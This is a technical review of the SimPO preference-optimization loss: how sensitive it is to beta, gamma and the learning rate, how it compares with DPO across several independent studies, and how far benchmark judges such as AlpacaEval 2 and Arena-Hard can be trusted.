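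Meng and colleagues' explanation is that DPO already has a margin for each pair. The gradient weights suggest a more specific reason. At the start of DPO training, every reward gap is zero, so adding γ raises every pair's weight from 0.5 to the same higher value. This changes only the overall scale of the update, which the Adam optimizer largely cancels. Later, the margin keeps the weights from shrinking as the gaps widen, but a smaller β has much the same effect, and both teams had already tuned β. In SimPO, the gaps differ from the first step, so γ immediately changes the pairs' relative weights.

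### Reward accuracy and the quality of responses

When Meng and colleagues raised γ on Mistral-Base, reward accuracy kept rising, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins also spread out the reward gaps and lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses. Wu and colleagues saw the same side effect when they raised γ in SimPO.

The gradient weights help explain both halves of this result. With γ = 0, a pair with no gap has about four times the weight of a pair with a gap of 2. With γ = 1.6, it has only about twice the weight. With a moderate margin, training thus continues on pairs that are barely in the right order, which plausibly helps the ordering carry over to new pairs. When γ is far above the gaps, however, the loss is close to $\gamma - \Delta r$ and every pair has a weight near 1, so training widens all gaps at nearly full strength.

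The chosen response's average log-probability can't rise above zero, so very large gaps have to come mainly from lowering the rejected response's average, which has no lower limit. Yuan and colleagues showed that this can make chosen responses less probable too. Reward accuracy doesn't measure this decline. In the earlier example where both averages fell as the gap widened, the pair still counts as correct, although the geometric mean of the chosen response's token probabilities fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The lost probability went to other tokens, and the pair doesn't show whether those tokens lead to good responses.

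Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between learning the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated. Other losses have a similar problem. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that very large gaps can lower win rates, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization with DPO, IPO and SLiC in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. IPO and SLiC stop widening the gap at a target, so a cap evidently doesn't prevent the problem by itself. Reward accuracy can show whether a model has learned the labels, but using it to choose γ would favor margins that are too large. Developers have to compare the responses the trained models write.

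## How sensitive SimPO is to beta, gamma and the learning rate

Before training with SimPO, a developer has to choose β, γ and the learning rate, which scales every update to the model's parameters. Meng and colleagues searched over two values of β (2.0 and 2.5), six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6, and four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. A full grid of these has 48 combinations. DPO's has 12, since it has no γ and they tried three values of β. Their final settings vary a good deal:

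| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM labels | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 10⁻⁶ |

For the released Gemma-2 model, the SimPO paper gives the learning rate, 8 × 10⁻⁷, but not β or γ.

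The ratio γ/β, which is the target gap in average log-probability, varies almost sevenfold across the four original settings. Meng and colleagues suggest that β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 work well in all four, but their own γ falls outside that range for both Mistral models. Those two values, 1.6 and 0.3, are the largest and smallest they tried, so the best γ may lie outside the grid. The best learning rates for Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct may also lie outside the search range, because the chosen rates are the lowest and highest tried.

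Batches of 128 pairs and a single pass over the data were chosen after preliminary runs with batches of 32, 64 and 128 pairs and one to three passes.

### Two conventions for the margin

Training libraries differ in whether they take γ or γ/β as a setting. PyTorch's ready-made SimPO loss takes γ directly, with defaults of β = 2.0 and γ = 0.5. ModelScope's *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, a guide to the ms-swift training library, gives defaults of β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0. The default losses therefore differ, with a target gap per token (γ/β) of 0.25 in PyTorch and 0.5 in ms-swift.

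Mixing up the conventions does more damage. The later Llama-3 setting uses β = 10 and γ = 3, so the ratio γ/β is 0.3. If someone enters 3 in software that takes the ratio, γ becomes 30, and the target is for chosen tokens to be about 20 times as probable as rejected ones in geometric mean. If they enter 0.3 in software that takes γ, the target is 0.03 per token, which is almost no margin. Both values are legal, so neither mistake should trigger an error.

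Im and colleagues write the margin as βγ, which makes their γ the per-token target. However, the values they tried, from 0.4 to 2.0, look like the usual range for SimPO's γ, which is the whole margin. Their Mistral setting of β = 3.0 and γ = 1.6 gives a margin of 4.8 if their code follows the formula, and 1.6 if it uses γ directly as the margin.

### What β does to the gradient

Let δ be the chosen response's average log-probability minus the rejected one's, before multiplying by β. The loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\delta - \gamma)$, and the size of its derivative with respect to δ is

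$$\beta \, \sigma(\gamma - \beta\delta)$$

The β in front scales the gradient of every pair equally, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels that. The β inside the logistic function sets how quickly the gradient fades as a pair becomes better separated, so it changes how much pairs count relative to one another. The last two columns of this table are the two Llama-3-Instruct settings:

| δ | β = 5, γ = 0 | β = 10, γ = 0 | β = 2.5, γ = 1.4 | β = 10, γ = 3 |
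|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.62 | 0.009 |

Without a margin, doubling β from 5 to 10 doubles the gradient on a pair with no gap but cuts it by more than four fifths on a pair with a gap of 0.5. Fan and colleagues conclude that β filters pairs as well as scaling the gradient, since a larger β puts more weight on pairs in the wrong order and drops pairs that are already well separated. They argue that β is hard to tune because these two effects can't be separated.

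Their description holds only for large enough gaps. Differentiating the expression above with γ = 0 shows that raising β lowers a pair's gradient once βδ exceeds about 1.28. For a gap of 0.5, this happens above β = 2.6, and for a gap of 0.1 only above β = 12.8. Meng and colleagues' original choice between 2.0 and 2.5 therefore had little effect on which pairs influenced training most, but the move to 10 had a large effect.

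Adding a margin makes the gradient fade at a larger gap. With β = 10 and γ = 3, a pair with a gap of 0.5 still has a gradient of 1.2, compared with 0.07 without the margin. A pair with a gap of 1 has about a thousandth of the gradient of a pair with no gap, compared with about a third under the earlier Llama-3 setting. Because the target gap is γ/β, γ has to change along with β. If γ had stayed at 1.4 when β went up to 10, the target gap would have shrunk from 0.56 to 0.14.

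### Whether the best β depends on the data

Fan and colleagues recommend a small β for low-gap data, in which the two responses in most pairs have similar average log-probabilities, so that all pairs contribute to training. For high-gap data they recommend a large β, which concentrates training on the pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. They cite an earlier DPO experiment in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on low-gap data and raised it from 7% to 31% on high-gap data. This is only indirect evidence about SimPO, because DPO's β multiplies the change in log-probabilities since the start of training, so every pair in any dataset starts with a gap of zero.

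SimPO's published settings don't follow the recommendation. Fan and colleagues classify the ArmoRM-labelled data as low-gap, since a strong reward model can tell apart responses of similar quality, and the PairRM-labelled data as high-gap. Yet Meng and colleagues used β = 10 with the ArmoRM labels and β = 2.5 with the PairRM labels. They may have missed better values because their original grid stopped at 2.5, but a large β can clearly work on low-gap data.

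The Pythia 2.8B test described earlier doesn't settle the question either, because β was 2 for the low-gap data and 10 for the high-gap data. The run that failed, with a win rate of 3.2%, had β = 2 and γ = 6. With those values, σ(γ − βδ) is 0.998 for a pair with no gap and 0.98 for a pair with a gap of 1, so the loss treats the two pairs almost the same. With β = 10 and the same γ, the value for the pair with a gap of 1 falls to 0.02. The difference in β alone could therefore explain the failed run. Training on each dataset with the other's β would have separated the effect of β from that of the data.

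### β, KL divergence and the win rate

In DPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. SimPO's loss has no reference model, but Meng and colleagues found that a larger β also kept its policy closer to the starting model. They trained Mistral-Base with several values of β and measured the KL divergence from that model on held-out chosen responses. The divergence fell as β rose for both methods, more sharply for DPO at high values, and SimPO's stayed reasonably small throughout.

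This follows from the loss. A larger β lets the model represent the same preference with a smaller change in its probabilities, so training doesn't have to move it as far. In the earlier example, where 75% of raters prefer one response and γ = 0, the best reward gap is 1.10, which is a gap in average log-probability of 1.10/β. With β = 2 that gap is 0.55, so the geometric mean of the token probabilities has to be about 1.7 times as high for the preferred response as for the other. With β = 10 the gap is 0.11 and the ratio is about 1.1.

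On Mistral-Base, a smaller β could raise the length-controlled win rate despite a higher KL divergence from the starting model. Meng and colleagues suspect that a weak starting model is not worth staying close to. On Llama-3-Instruct, a much stronger starting model, they saw better results with a large β such as 10. They later passed on a suggestion from researchers at Meta that values around 10 could work better in general.

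The published scores don't show how much the larger β helps. Between the two Llama-3-Instruct versions, SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, but the labels changed along with β and γ. DPO's rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2% with the same new labels. SimPO gained only about one point more than DPO, so the better labels probably account for most of SimPO's improvement.

### The disagreement over γ

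According to SimPO's developers, the learning rate is the most critical choice, while a well-tuned γ gives a modest improvement. Xiao and colleagues, who built SimPER to avoid such tuning, describe SimPO as highly sensitive to γ and unstable across models. The length-controlled win rates in Meng and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Change | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
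|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | learning rate 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7, 44.6, 38.8 |
| Gemma-2 | learning rate 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁷, 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.0, 72.4, 71.7 |
| Mistral-Base | γ = 1.6, then 0 | 21.5, 16.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | γ = 0.3, then 0 | 32.1, 30.9 |

In absolute terms, the learning rate on Llama-3 has by far the largest effect, but the models started from very different levels. Halving the learning rate on Llama-3 lost about a third of the improvement over the starting model, and so did removing the margin on Mistral-Base. Each change had little effect on the other two models, with differences about the size of the standard deviation that Meng and colleagues report for raw win rates (1.2 to 1.4 points for SimPO in the four original settings). "Modest" therefore understates the effect of γ on Mistral-Base, though it fits Mistral-Instruct.

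A poor choice of learning rate or margin can also ruin a run. SimPO's developers warn that a model trained with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can write incoherent or endlessly repeated text, and the Pythia run with a win rate of 3.2% used far too large a margin. Raising the learning rate has a drawback even within the usual range, since on Llama-3 the rate that gave the best chat scores also lowered math and knowledge scores.

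Xiao and colleagues base their claim on MT-Bench scores for SimPO at several values of γ on different models. MT-Bench is too insensitive to show whether a small difference in score between two values of γ is real. Removing length normalization on Mistral-Base nearly halved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, but the MT-Bench score with GPT-4 as the judge stayed at 7.3. Training Llama-3-Instruct with SimPO raised the same win rate from 26.0% to 44.7%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 8.0.

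Xiao and colleagues themselves note that MT-Bench separates methods poorly. Their results on other benchmarks compare SimPER with tuned versions of SimPO, so they don't show how scores change with γ. The SimPO paper better supports a milder claim, that γ is worth tuning. In its experiments, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate on Mistral-Base rose and then fell as γ increased. The best γ also differs between models, so a developer can't simply copy it from one to another. SimPO can benefit from tuning γ without being unstable.

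### Independent searches

Im and colleagues ran a wider search in 2026 on three models, using UltraFeedback pairs and a single pass over the data. For each model they tried three values of β from 0.3 to 3.0, five of γ and three learning rates, or 45 combinations. The table gives the selected settings, with γ as they report it, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent:

| | β | γ | Learning rate | Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
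|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.0 | 1.6 | 10⁻⁷ | 18.2 | 23.7 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 18.8 | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

On the Mistral and Llama models, the best β was the largest they tried, which fits the later advice to use higher values. The learning rates they selected are three to five times lower than Meng and colleagues' for the corresponding Instruct models. This may be because Meng and colleagues trained those models on responses sampled from the models themselves, whereas UltraFeedback contains text from other models. The rate for Mistral is below the range that Meng and colleagues searched, and the rate for Llama is at the lower end of that range.

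OLMo is a weaker model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, and SimPO barely improved it. The best results came from the smallest β, γ and learning rate on the grid, in effect the settings that changed the model least. The data can't be the whole problem, because DPO doubled the win rate with the same pairs. When Im and colleagues added their penalty on changes in the two responses' total probability, the selected learning rate tripled, the selected γ rose to 1.6 and the win rate reached 8.7%. This suggests that SimPO needed such small updates on OLMo because its loss has no term that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

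Im and colleagues report only the selected settings for each model, so we can't tell how quickly results worsen around them. They also chose those settings by a weak measure, the win rate on the original AlpacaEval, which compares a model with an old version of GPT-3.5. The Llama model won 90.0% of those comparisons before training and 88.9% after the selected SimPO run, although its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by eight points. The Mistral model shows the same pattern. They might have chosen different values if they had used AlpacaEval 2.

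When the learning rate was too high, no value of γ that Çağatan and Akgün tried on Pythia 1B prevented overoptimization. This suggests choosing the learning rate before γ.

### A tuning procedure

SimPO's developers recommend trying learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and γ/β ratios of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4. None of the four original settings has a ratio in that range, so it is a place to start rather than a limit. Together with the experiments above, this advice supports the following order:

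1. Check whether the software expects γ or γ/β, and record the ratio in either case.
2. Fix β at 2.5 and the ratio at 0.3, and try the three learning rates. If the lowest one wins, go down to 10⁻⁷, especially with a weak starting model or with responses written by other models.
3. Try β = 10 at the same ratio, so that the target gap per token doesn't change. Raising β while holding γ fixed would test a smaller margin at the same time.
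4. Vary the ratio, including zero, and extend the range if the best value is at its edge.
5. If β or the ratio has moved a long way, try the neighboring learning rates again.

This takes about eight runs before any extensions, compared with 48 for a full grid, but it can miss a good combination that the grid would find. At each step, the developer should evaluate responses to prompts set aside for tuning, using a judge that compares two answers side by side, and correct for length. Choosing by reward accuracy would favor too large a margin, and MT-Bench is too coarse. The evaluation should also include a few math and knowledge questions.

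The procedure is for training that updates all the model's parameters. ModelScope found that SimPO performed poorly with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen, and recommends full fine-tuning. The guide's example run trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer in Chinese at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the highest rate in Meng and colleagues' search. The chosen responses are in Chinese and the rejected ones in English, so the run is meant to change the model's behavior much more than the UltraFeedback experiments were. That makes its learning rate a poor default for ordinary preference data.

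## The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard gains and how far they hold up

The main evidence for SimPO is its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods, and SimPO beat DPO on both benchmarks in all four settings. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and win rates for Arena-Hard, in percent. "Best other" means the strongest of the seven other methods in that row.

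| | Starting model | DPO | Best other | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 17.4 (R-DPO) | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 (R-DPO) | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-Base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 (R-DPO) | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 41.1 (R-DPO) | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Base | 1.3 | 10.4 | 8.0 (R-DPO) | 16.6 | 6.2 |
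| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct | 12.6 | 16.3 | 22.6 (CPO) | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-Base | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.8 (IPO) | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-Instruct | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.1 (R-DPO) | 33.8 | 1.2 |

The abstract reports SimPO's largest leads over DPO, which are 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 (with Mistral-Base) and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard (with Llama-3-Base). Averaged over the four settings, the lead is 5.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard.

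On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence intervals for SimPO and DPO don't overlap in three of the settings. On Llama-3-Base, for example, SimPO's runs from 21.6 to 25.4 and DPO's from 14.1 to 18.1. On Llama-3-Instruct the intervals overlap heavily (32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO, 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO), so SimPO's 1.2-point lead could easily be chance. CPO leads SimPO on Mistral-Instruct, but their intervals also overlap.

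Meng and colleagues suggest that CPO may have done well there because Arena-Hard has no length penalty. CPO's responses averaged 812 tokens and SimPO's 539. The same objection applies to SimPO's own leads over DPO, which are largest where its responses are longest relative to DPO's:

| Arena-Hard | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO's length relative to DPO's | +25% | +11% | +4% | −5% |
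| SimPO's lead (points) | 7.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

Four settings are too few to establish that length caused the Arena-Hard gains, and longer responses don't always score higher. On Mistral-Base, ORPO's responses were longer than SimPO's, but ORPO scored only 7.0%. Even so, some of SimPO's 7.5-point lead on Llama-3-Base probably comes from length. The AlpacaEval 2 leads are better evidence because they include a length correction.

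MT-Bench shows almost no difference between SimPO and DPO, and their scores are identical in all four settings when GPT-4 is the judge. MT-Bench is poor at separating similar models, so these results don't show that the two methods are equally good, but they also don't support the paper's claim that SimPO performs best across all benchmarks.

Some baseline scores in the SimPO paper differ between the main table and the appendix. For Llama-3-Base, CPO has a length-controlled win rate of 10.8% and an Arena-Hard score of 5.8% in the main table, but 12.3% and 11.6% in the appendix. Both tables list the same three sets of AlpacaEval 2 scores for CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF but assign them to different methods, which looks like a copying error. The Arena-Hard scores for these methods also differ, as do a few on Mistral-Base, where R-DPO has 8.0% in one table and 9.9% in the other. These mismatches don't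 affect the comparison with DPO.

### Better labels on Llama-3-Instruct

Relabelling the Llama-3-Instruct data with ArmoRM improved both methods:

| | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Length, AlpacaEval 2 (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, PairRM labels | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 1,883 |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 1,825 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 2,000 |
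| SimPO, ArmoRM labels | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 1,777 |

The new labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, which is more than SimPO's lead over DPO with either set of labels. DPO with the new labels also beat SimPO with the old ones on every measure in the table except length. For a developer with this model and these prompts, improving the reward model would have helped more than switching from DPO to SimPO.

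With the ArmoRM labels, SimPO and DPO have the same raw win rate. SimPO leads by 5.5 points after the length correction because its responses are 11% shorter. This is an advantage if users want concise answers, but it doesn't mean the judge preferred SimPO's responses more often. On Arena-Hard the two are 1.3 points apart, and IPO is slightly ahead of both at 36.6%.

Meng and colleagues conclude that a strong starting model and better preference data make the choice of algorithm matter less. SimPO's 2.6-point raw lead over DPO did disappear with the new labels, but its length-controlled lead grew slightly, from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

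### Tuning and selection

SimPO's hyperparameter search allowed 48 combinations, four times as many as DPO's, but this probably explains little of SimPO's lead. R-DPO's search also allowed 48, and its length-controlled win rate was at most 2.3 points above DPO's. SLiC-HF's allowed 64, and its length-controlled win rate was below DPO's in every setting.

A wider search also gives a method more chances to score well by luck. If every combination were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 0.8 points (typical for length-controlled win rates), the best of 48 would score about half a point higher than the best of 12, on average. The actual advantage should be smaller because every model answers the same prompts, which makes the errors correlated.

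The range of β values tested for DPO is a more serious concern than their number. Meng and colleagues tried nothing below 0.01, but in later searches on similar models, DPO did best at 0.003 and 0.005. Their DPO baseline may therefore have been too weak.

Meng and colleagues report each method's best performance after tuning and describe no separate set of prompts for choosing the settings. Choosing them on the test benchmarks would inflate every method's score, though not necessarily by the same amount. The choice of sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base may have favored DPO, because they tried five temperatures with the DPO model and then used the same one for every method.

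The published error ranges account for the limited number of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The four settings also aren't independent tests, because they all draw their preference-training prompts from UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges both benchmarks. A quirk of the prompts or the judge that favored SimPO in one setting could easily favor it in the others.

### A second judge and more passes over the data

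In their RainbowPO paper, Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They prepared the data the same way, with ArmoRM labels, trained for one or three passes, and used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a second judge. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent; LC stands for length-controlled.

| | GPT-4 Turbo, LC | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, LC | Llama-3-70B, raw | Average length |
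|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 38.0 | 37.4 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 1,989 |
| SimPO, one pass | 48.0 | 41.2 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 1,730 |
| DPO, three passes | 43.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 | 58.2 | 2,284 |
| Length-normalized DPO, three passes | 44.3 | 42.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 1,942 |
| SimPO, three passes | 48.4 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 56.5 | 1,843 |

After one pass over the training data, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO with the usual judge is 10 points, larger than in any of the original settings. After three passes, the lead is less than half that, because DPO improved with further training and SimPO barely did. In this experiment, training every method for a single pass, as Meng and colleagues did, would have made DPO look much worse than it does with more training.

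The single-pass result is still useful in practice because SimPO after one pass has a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO after three, with less than a third of the computation. DPO's extra training gave it a higher raw win rate, but its responses were about a third longer.

With Llama-3-70B as the second judge, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points after three passes when length is controlled, and trails by 1.7 points when it isn't. Length-normalized DPO is ahead of SimPO on both measures. There is little reason to trust one judge much more than the other, since Zhao and colleagues cite 68.5% agreement with human verdicts for GPT-4 Turbo and 67.5% for Llama-3-70B. Both judges favor SimPO after a single pass when length is controlled, but its advantage over fully trained DPO depends on the judge.

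Scores also vary between research groups. Meng and colleagues reported 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO on this model with ArmoRM labels, while Zhao and colleagues got 38.0% and 48.0% after one pass. These differences of roughly 10 and 6 points are both larger than SimPO's original 5.5-point lead over DPO. A SimPO score from one paper therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a DPO score from another, even if the model and the reward model match.

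### A wider search for DPO

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports the search that found the smaller values of β. It compares eight preference losses, using about 651 GPU-days in total. Its largest chat experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, closely resembles the Llama-3-Base setting. In that experiment, the search for DPO covered six values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 with three learning rates. The search for SimPO was narrower, with seven values of β, one learning rate and γ/β fixed at 0.5.

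| Llama 3.1 8B | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| ORPO, modified | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |

SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points on the length-controlled win rate, about one standard error of either score. On Arena-Hard it leads by 2.5 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the original Llama-3-Base setting, the leads were 3.8 and 7.5 points. DPO's best β was 0.003, well below the range Meng and colleagues searched, and a stronger DPO baseline probably accounts for much of the drop in SimPO's lead. However, the models and the supervised fine-tuning also differed, and SimPO might have gained from a wider search too.

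SimPO had no advantage over DPO on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.6%, compared with 11.4% for DPO. On TL;DR summaries, SimPO won 458 of 500 comparisons and DPO won 456, so that task was too easy to distinguish them.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score in a loss matters much less than whether the loss is *pairwise* or *pointwise*. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, as in DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. A pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise losses had length-controlled win rates between 26.8% and 28.3%, and the four pointwise ones between 20.8% and 23.2%. If this holds generally, SimPO works well mostly because it is pairwise, like DPO.

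The large lead over ORPO in the original comparison probably comes more from SimPO's lack of an SFT term than from a better reward. Meng and colleagues kept ORPO's SFT term, as its inventors intended. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained ORPO with and without that term. ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.4% with the term and 24.1% without it, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Adding an SFT term also lowered SimPO's score on this benchmark.

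Gorbatovski and colleagues then tested the methods on math problems, whose answers can be checked without a judge. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions and evaluated them on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME. SimPO and DPO performed in the same range at both sizes. At 14 billion parameters, pairwise losses again beat pointwise ones. SimPO's best β was 20 for both models, the largest value tried and about ten times the original setting for chat. SimPO's advantage over DPO did not appear in this test, which used different prompts, a different model family and a different grading method from the SimPO paper.

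### Normalized rewards and three more models

Im and colleagues trained three models with and without their penalty on changes in the two responses' total probability, which gives another comparison of plain DPO and SimPO. The standard errors of the length-controlled win rates are half a point or less, so sampling of the test prompts is unlikely to explain SimPO's leads on Llama and Mistral or its loss on OLMo. The table puts the leads from this study beside those from the other two groups, with negative numbers where DPO did better:

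| SimPO's lead over DPO (points) | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one pass | +10.0 | +3.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three passes | +4.8 | +0.6 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Im and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| Im and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +5.0 | +4.5 |
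| Im and colleagues, OLMo-7B-SFT | −3.8 | −4.5 |

Im and colleagues chose settings on AlpacaEval 1, which is better practice than choosing them on the final test, AlpacaEval 2, although both versions use the same 805 prompts. DPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 1 for all three models, including Mistral (94.7% to 90.9%), where SimPO leads on AlpacaEval 2. With Mistral and Llama, both methods win about nine in ten comparisons on AlpacaEval 1, so it is weak evidence of which method writes better answers.

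The search was again wider for SimPO, with 45 combinations against nine for DPO. For all three models, DPO did best at the lowest β in its range, which was 0.03 for Mistral and OLMo and 0.01 for Llama. Since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that even lower values worked better, SimPO's leads on Mistral and Llama may partly reflect a weak DPO baseline. A weak baseline can't explain the OLMo result, where DPO won despite the narrower search.

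Their normalized version of DPO, which divides by length and adds the penalty, allows a fairer comparison in one respect, because its search covered 45 combinations, as SimPO's did. Its length-controlled win rates were 25.5% on Mistral, 25.0% on Llama and 9.9% on OLMo, compared with 26.3%, 26.7% and 5.2% for SimPO. SimPO was thus slightly ahead on two models and well behind on the third. This doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, since the penalty and length normalization also changed the method.

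In a separate table in the same paper, plain length-normalized DPO scored 28.5% on Llama, above SimPO's 26.7%, but this comparison isn't reliable. The version with the penalty scored 29.4% in that table and 25.0% in the main results, so the two tables evidently come from different runs or evaluations.

The same experiments can be used to check the claim that SimPO's reward generalizes better. SimPO's accuracy in ranking held-out UltraFeedback pairs was about 1.5 points higher than DPO's on Mistral and Llama, but 11 points lower on OLMo. On HelpSteer2, which was not used in training, DPO was more accurate for all three models. On Anthropic's dialogue data, SimPO was more accurate for two of the three. Im and colleagues measured accuracy with a length-normalized reward for every method, so DPO's scores may differ from those under its own reward. Even so, the results show no consistent advantage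 for SimPO outside the dataset it was trained on.

### Which gains survive

None of these studies tunes SimPO and DPO with equally large searches that are wide enough to include each method's best values. SimPO's lead is most consistent on instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models after a length correction. In runs where DPO had either three passes or its own small search, that lead is 2.7 to 5.0 points, compared with 0.6 to 4.5 points without the correction. It is unknown how much of the lead would remain after a search over lower values of β.

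The evidence is more mixed for base models fine-tuned on UltraChat. In Xiao, Chen and colleagues' experiments on cutting responses to equal lengths, ordinary SimPO beat ordinary DPO by 7.1 points on Mistral-Base and 11.1 on Llama-3-Base. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a difference of less than a point on a closely related Llama model. On the Llama models, SimPO scored about 28% in both studies, while DPO scored 16.9% in the first and 26.8% in the second, so the results differ mostly in how well DPO performed. A large lead for SimPO in this setting is a reason to check DPO's β and learning rate before crediting the new reward.

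SimPO lost by a clear margin on OLMo, so it isn't safe to assume that SimPO is always at least as good. OLMo is the only model in these comparisons where this happened, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

### What the benchmarks measure

According to figures Zhao and colleagues cite, about a third of GPT-4 Turbo's individual verdicts differ from a human's. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of the random error but none of the judge's systematic preferences.

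One of those preferences is for length. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the number of characters, but not for headings, lists or a confident tone.

A judge that rewards detail and structure could easily prefer the less accurate of two answers, as in an example that Meng and colleagues chose to show the benefit of the Instruct setting. Asked which language people speak in Argentina, Llama-3-Instruct trained with SimPO named Rioplatense Spanish and added a numbered list of its features. Meng and colleagues consider this better formatted than GPT-4 Turbo's answer, a single paragraph. But the list wrongly says that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" as "sh", the sound they use for "ll" and "y". GPT-4 Turbo's answer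 has no such error.

A high score on the SimPO paper's leaderboard also need not mean a more capable model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO has a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, ahead of Anthropic's much larger Claude 3 Opus at 40.5% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 34.4%. DPO brings the same 8-billion-parameter model to 40.3%. The small model wrote the training responses itself, so it could hardly have learned much new from them. More likely, both methods trained it to produce the kind of answer that reward models and GPT-4 Turbo rate highly. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well each loss trains a model to match those preferences than of the model's knowledge or reasoning.

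Researchers have also shown that a model can score highly on automatic benchmarks of this kind by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt. The answer has to be designed to fool the judge, and SimPO training doesn't produce such answers, but the result shows how much a score can overstate the quality of the responses.

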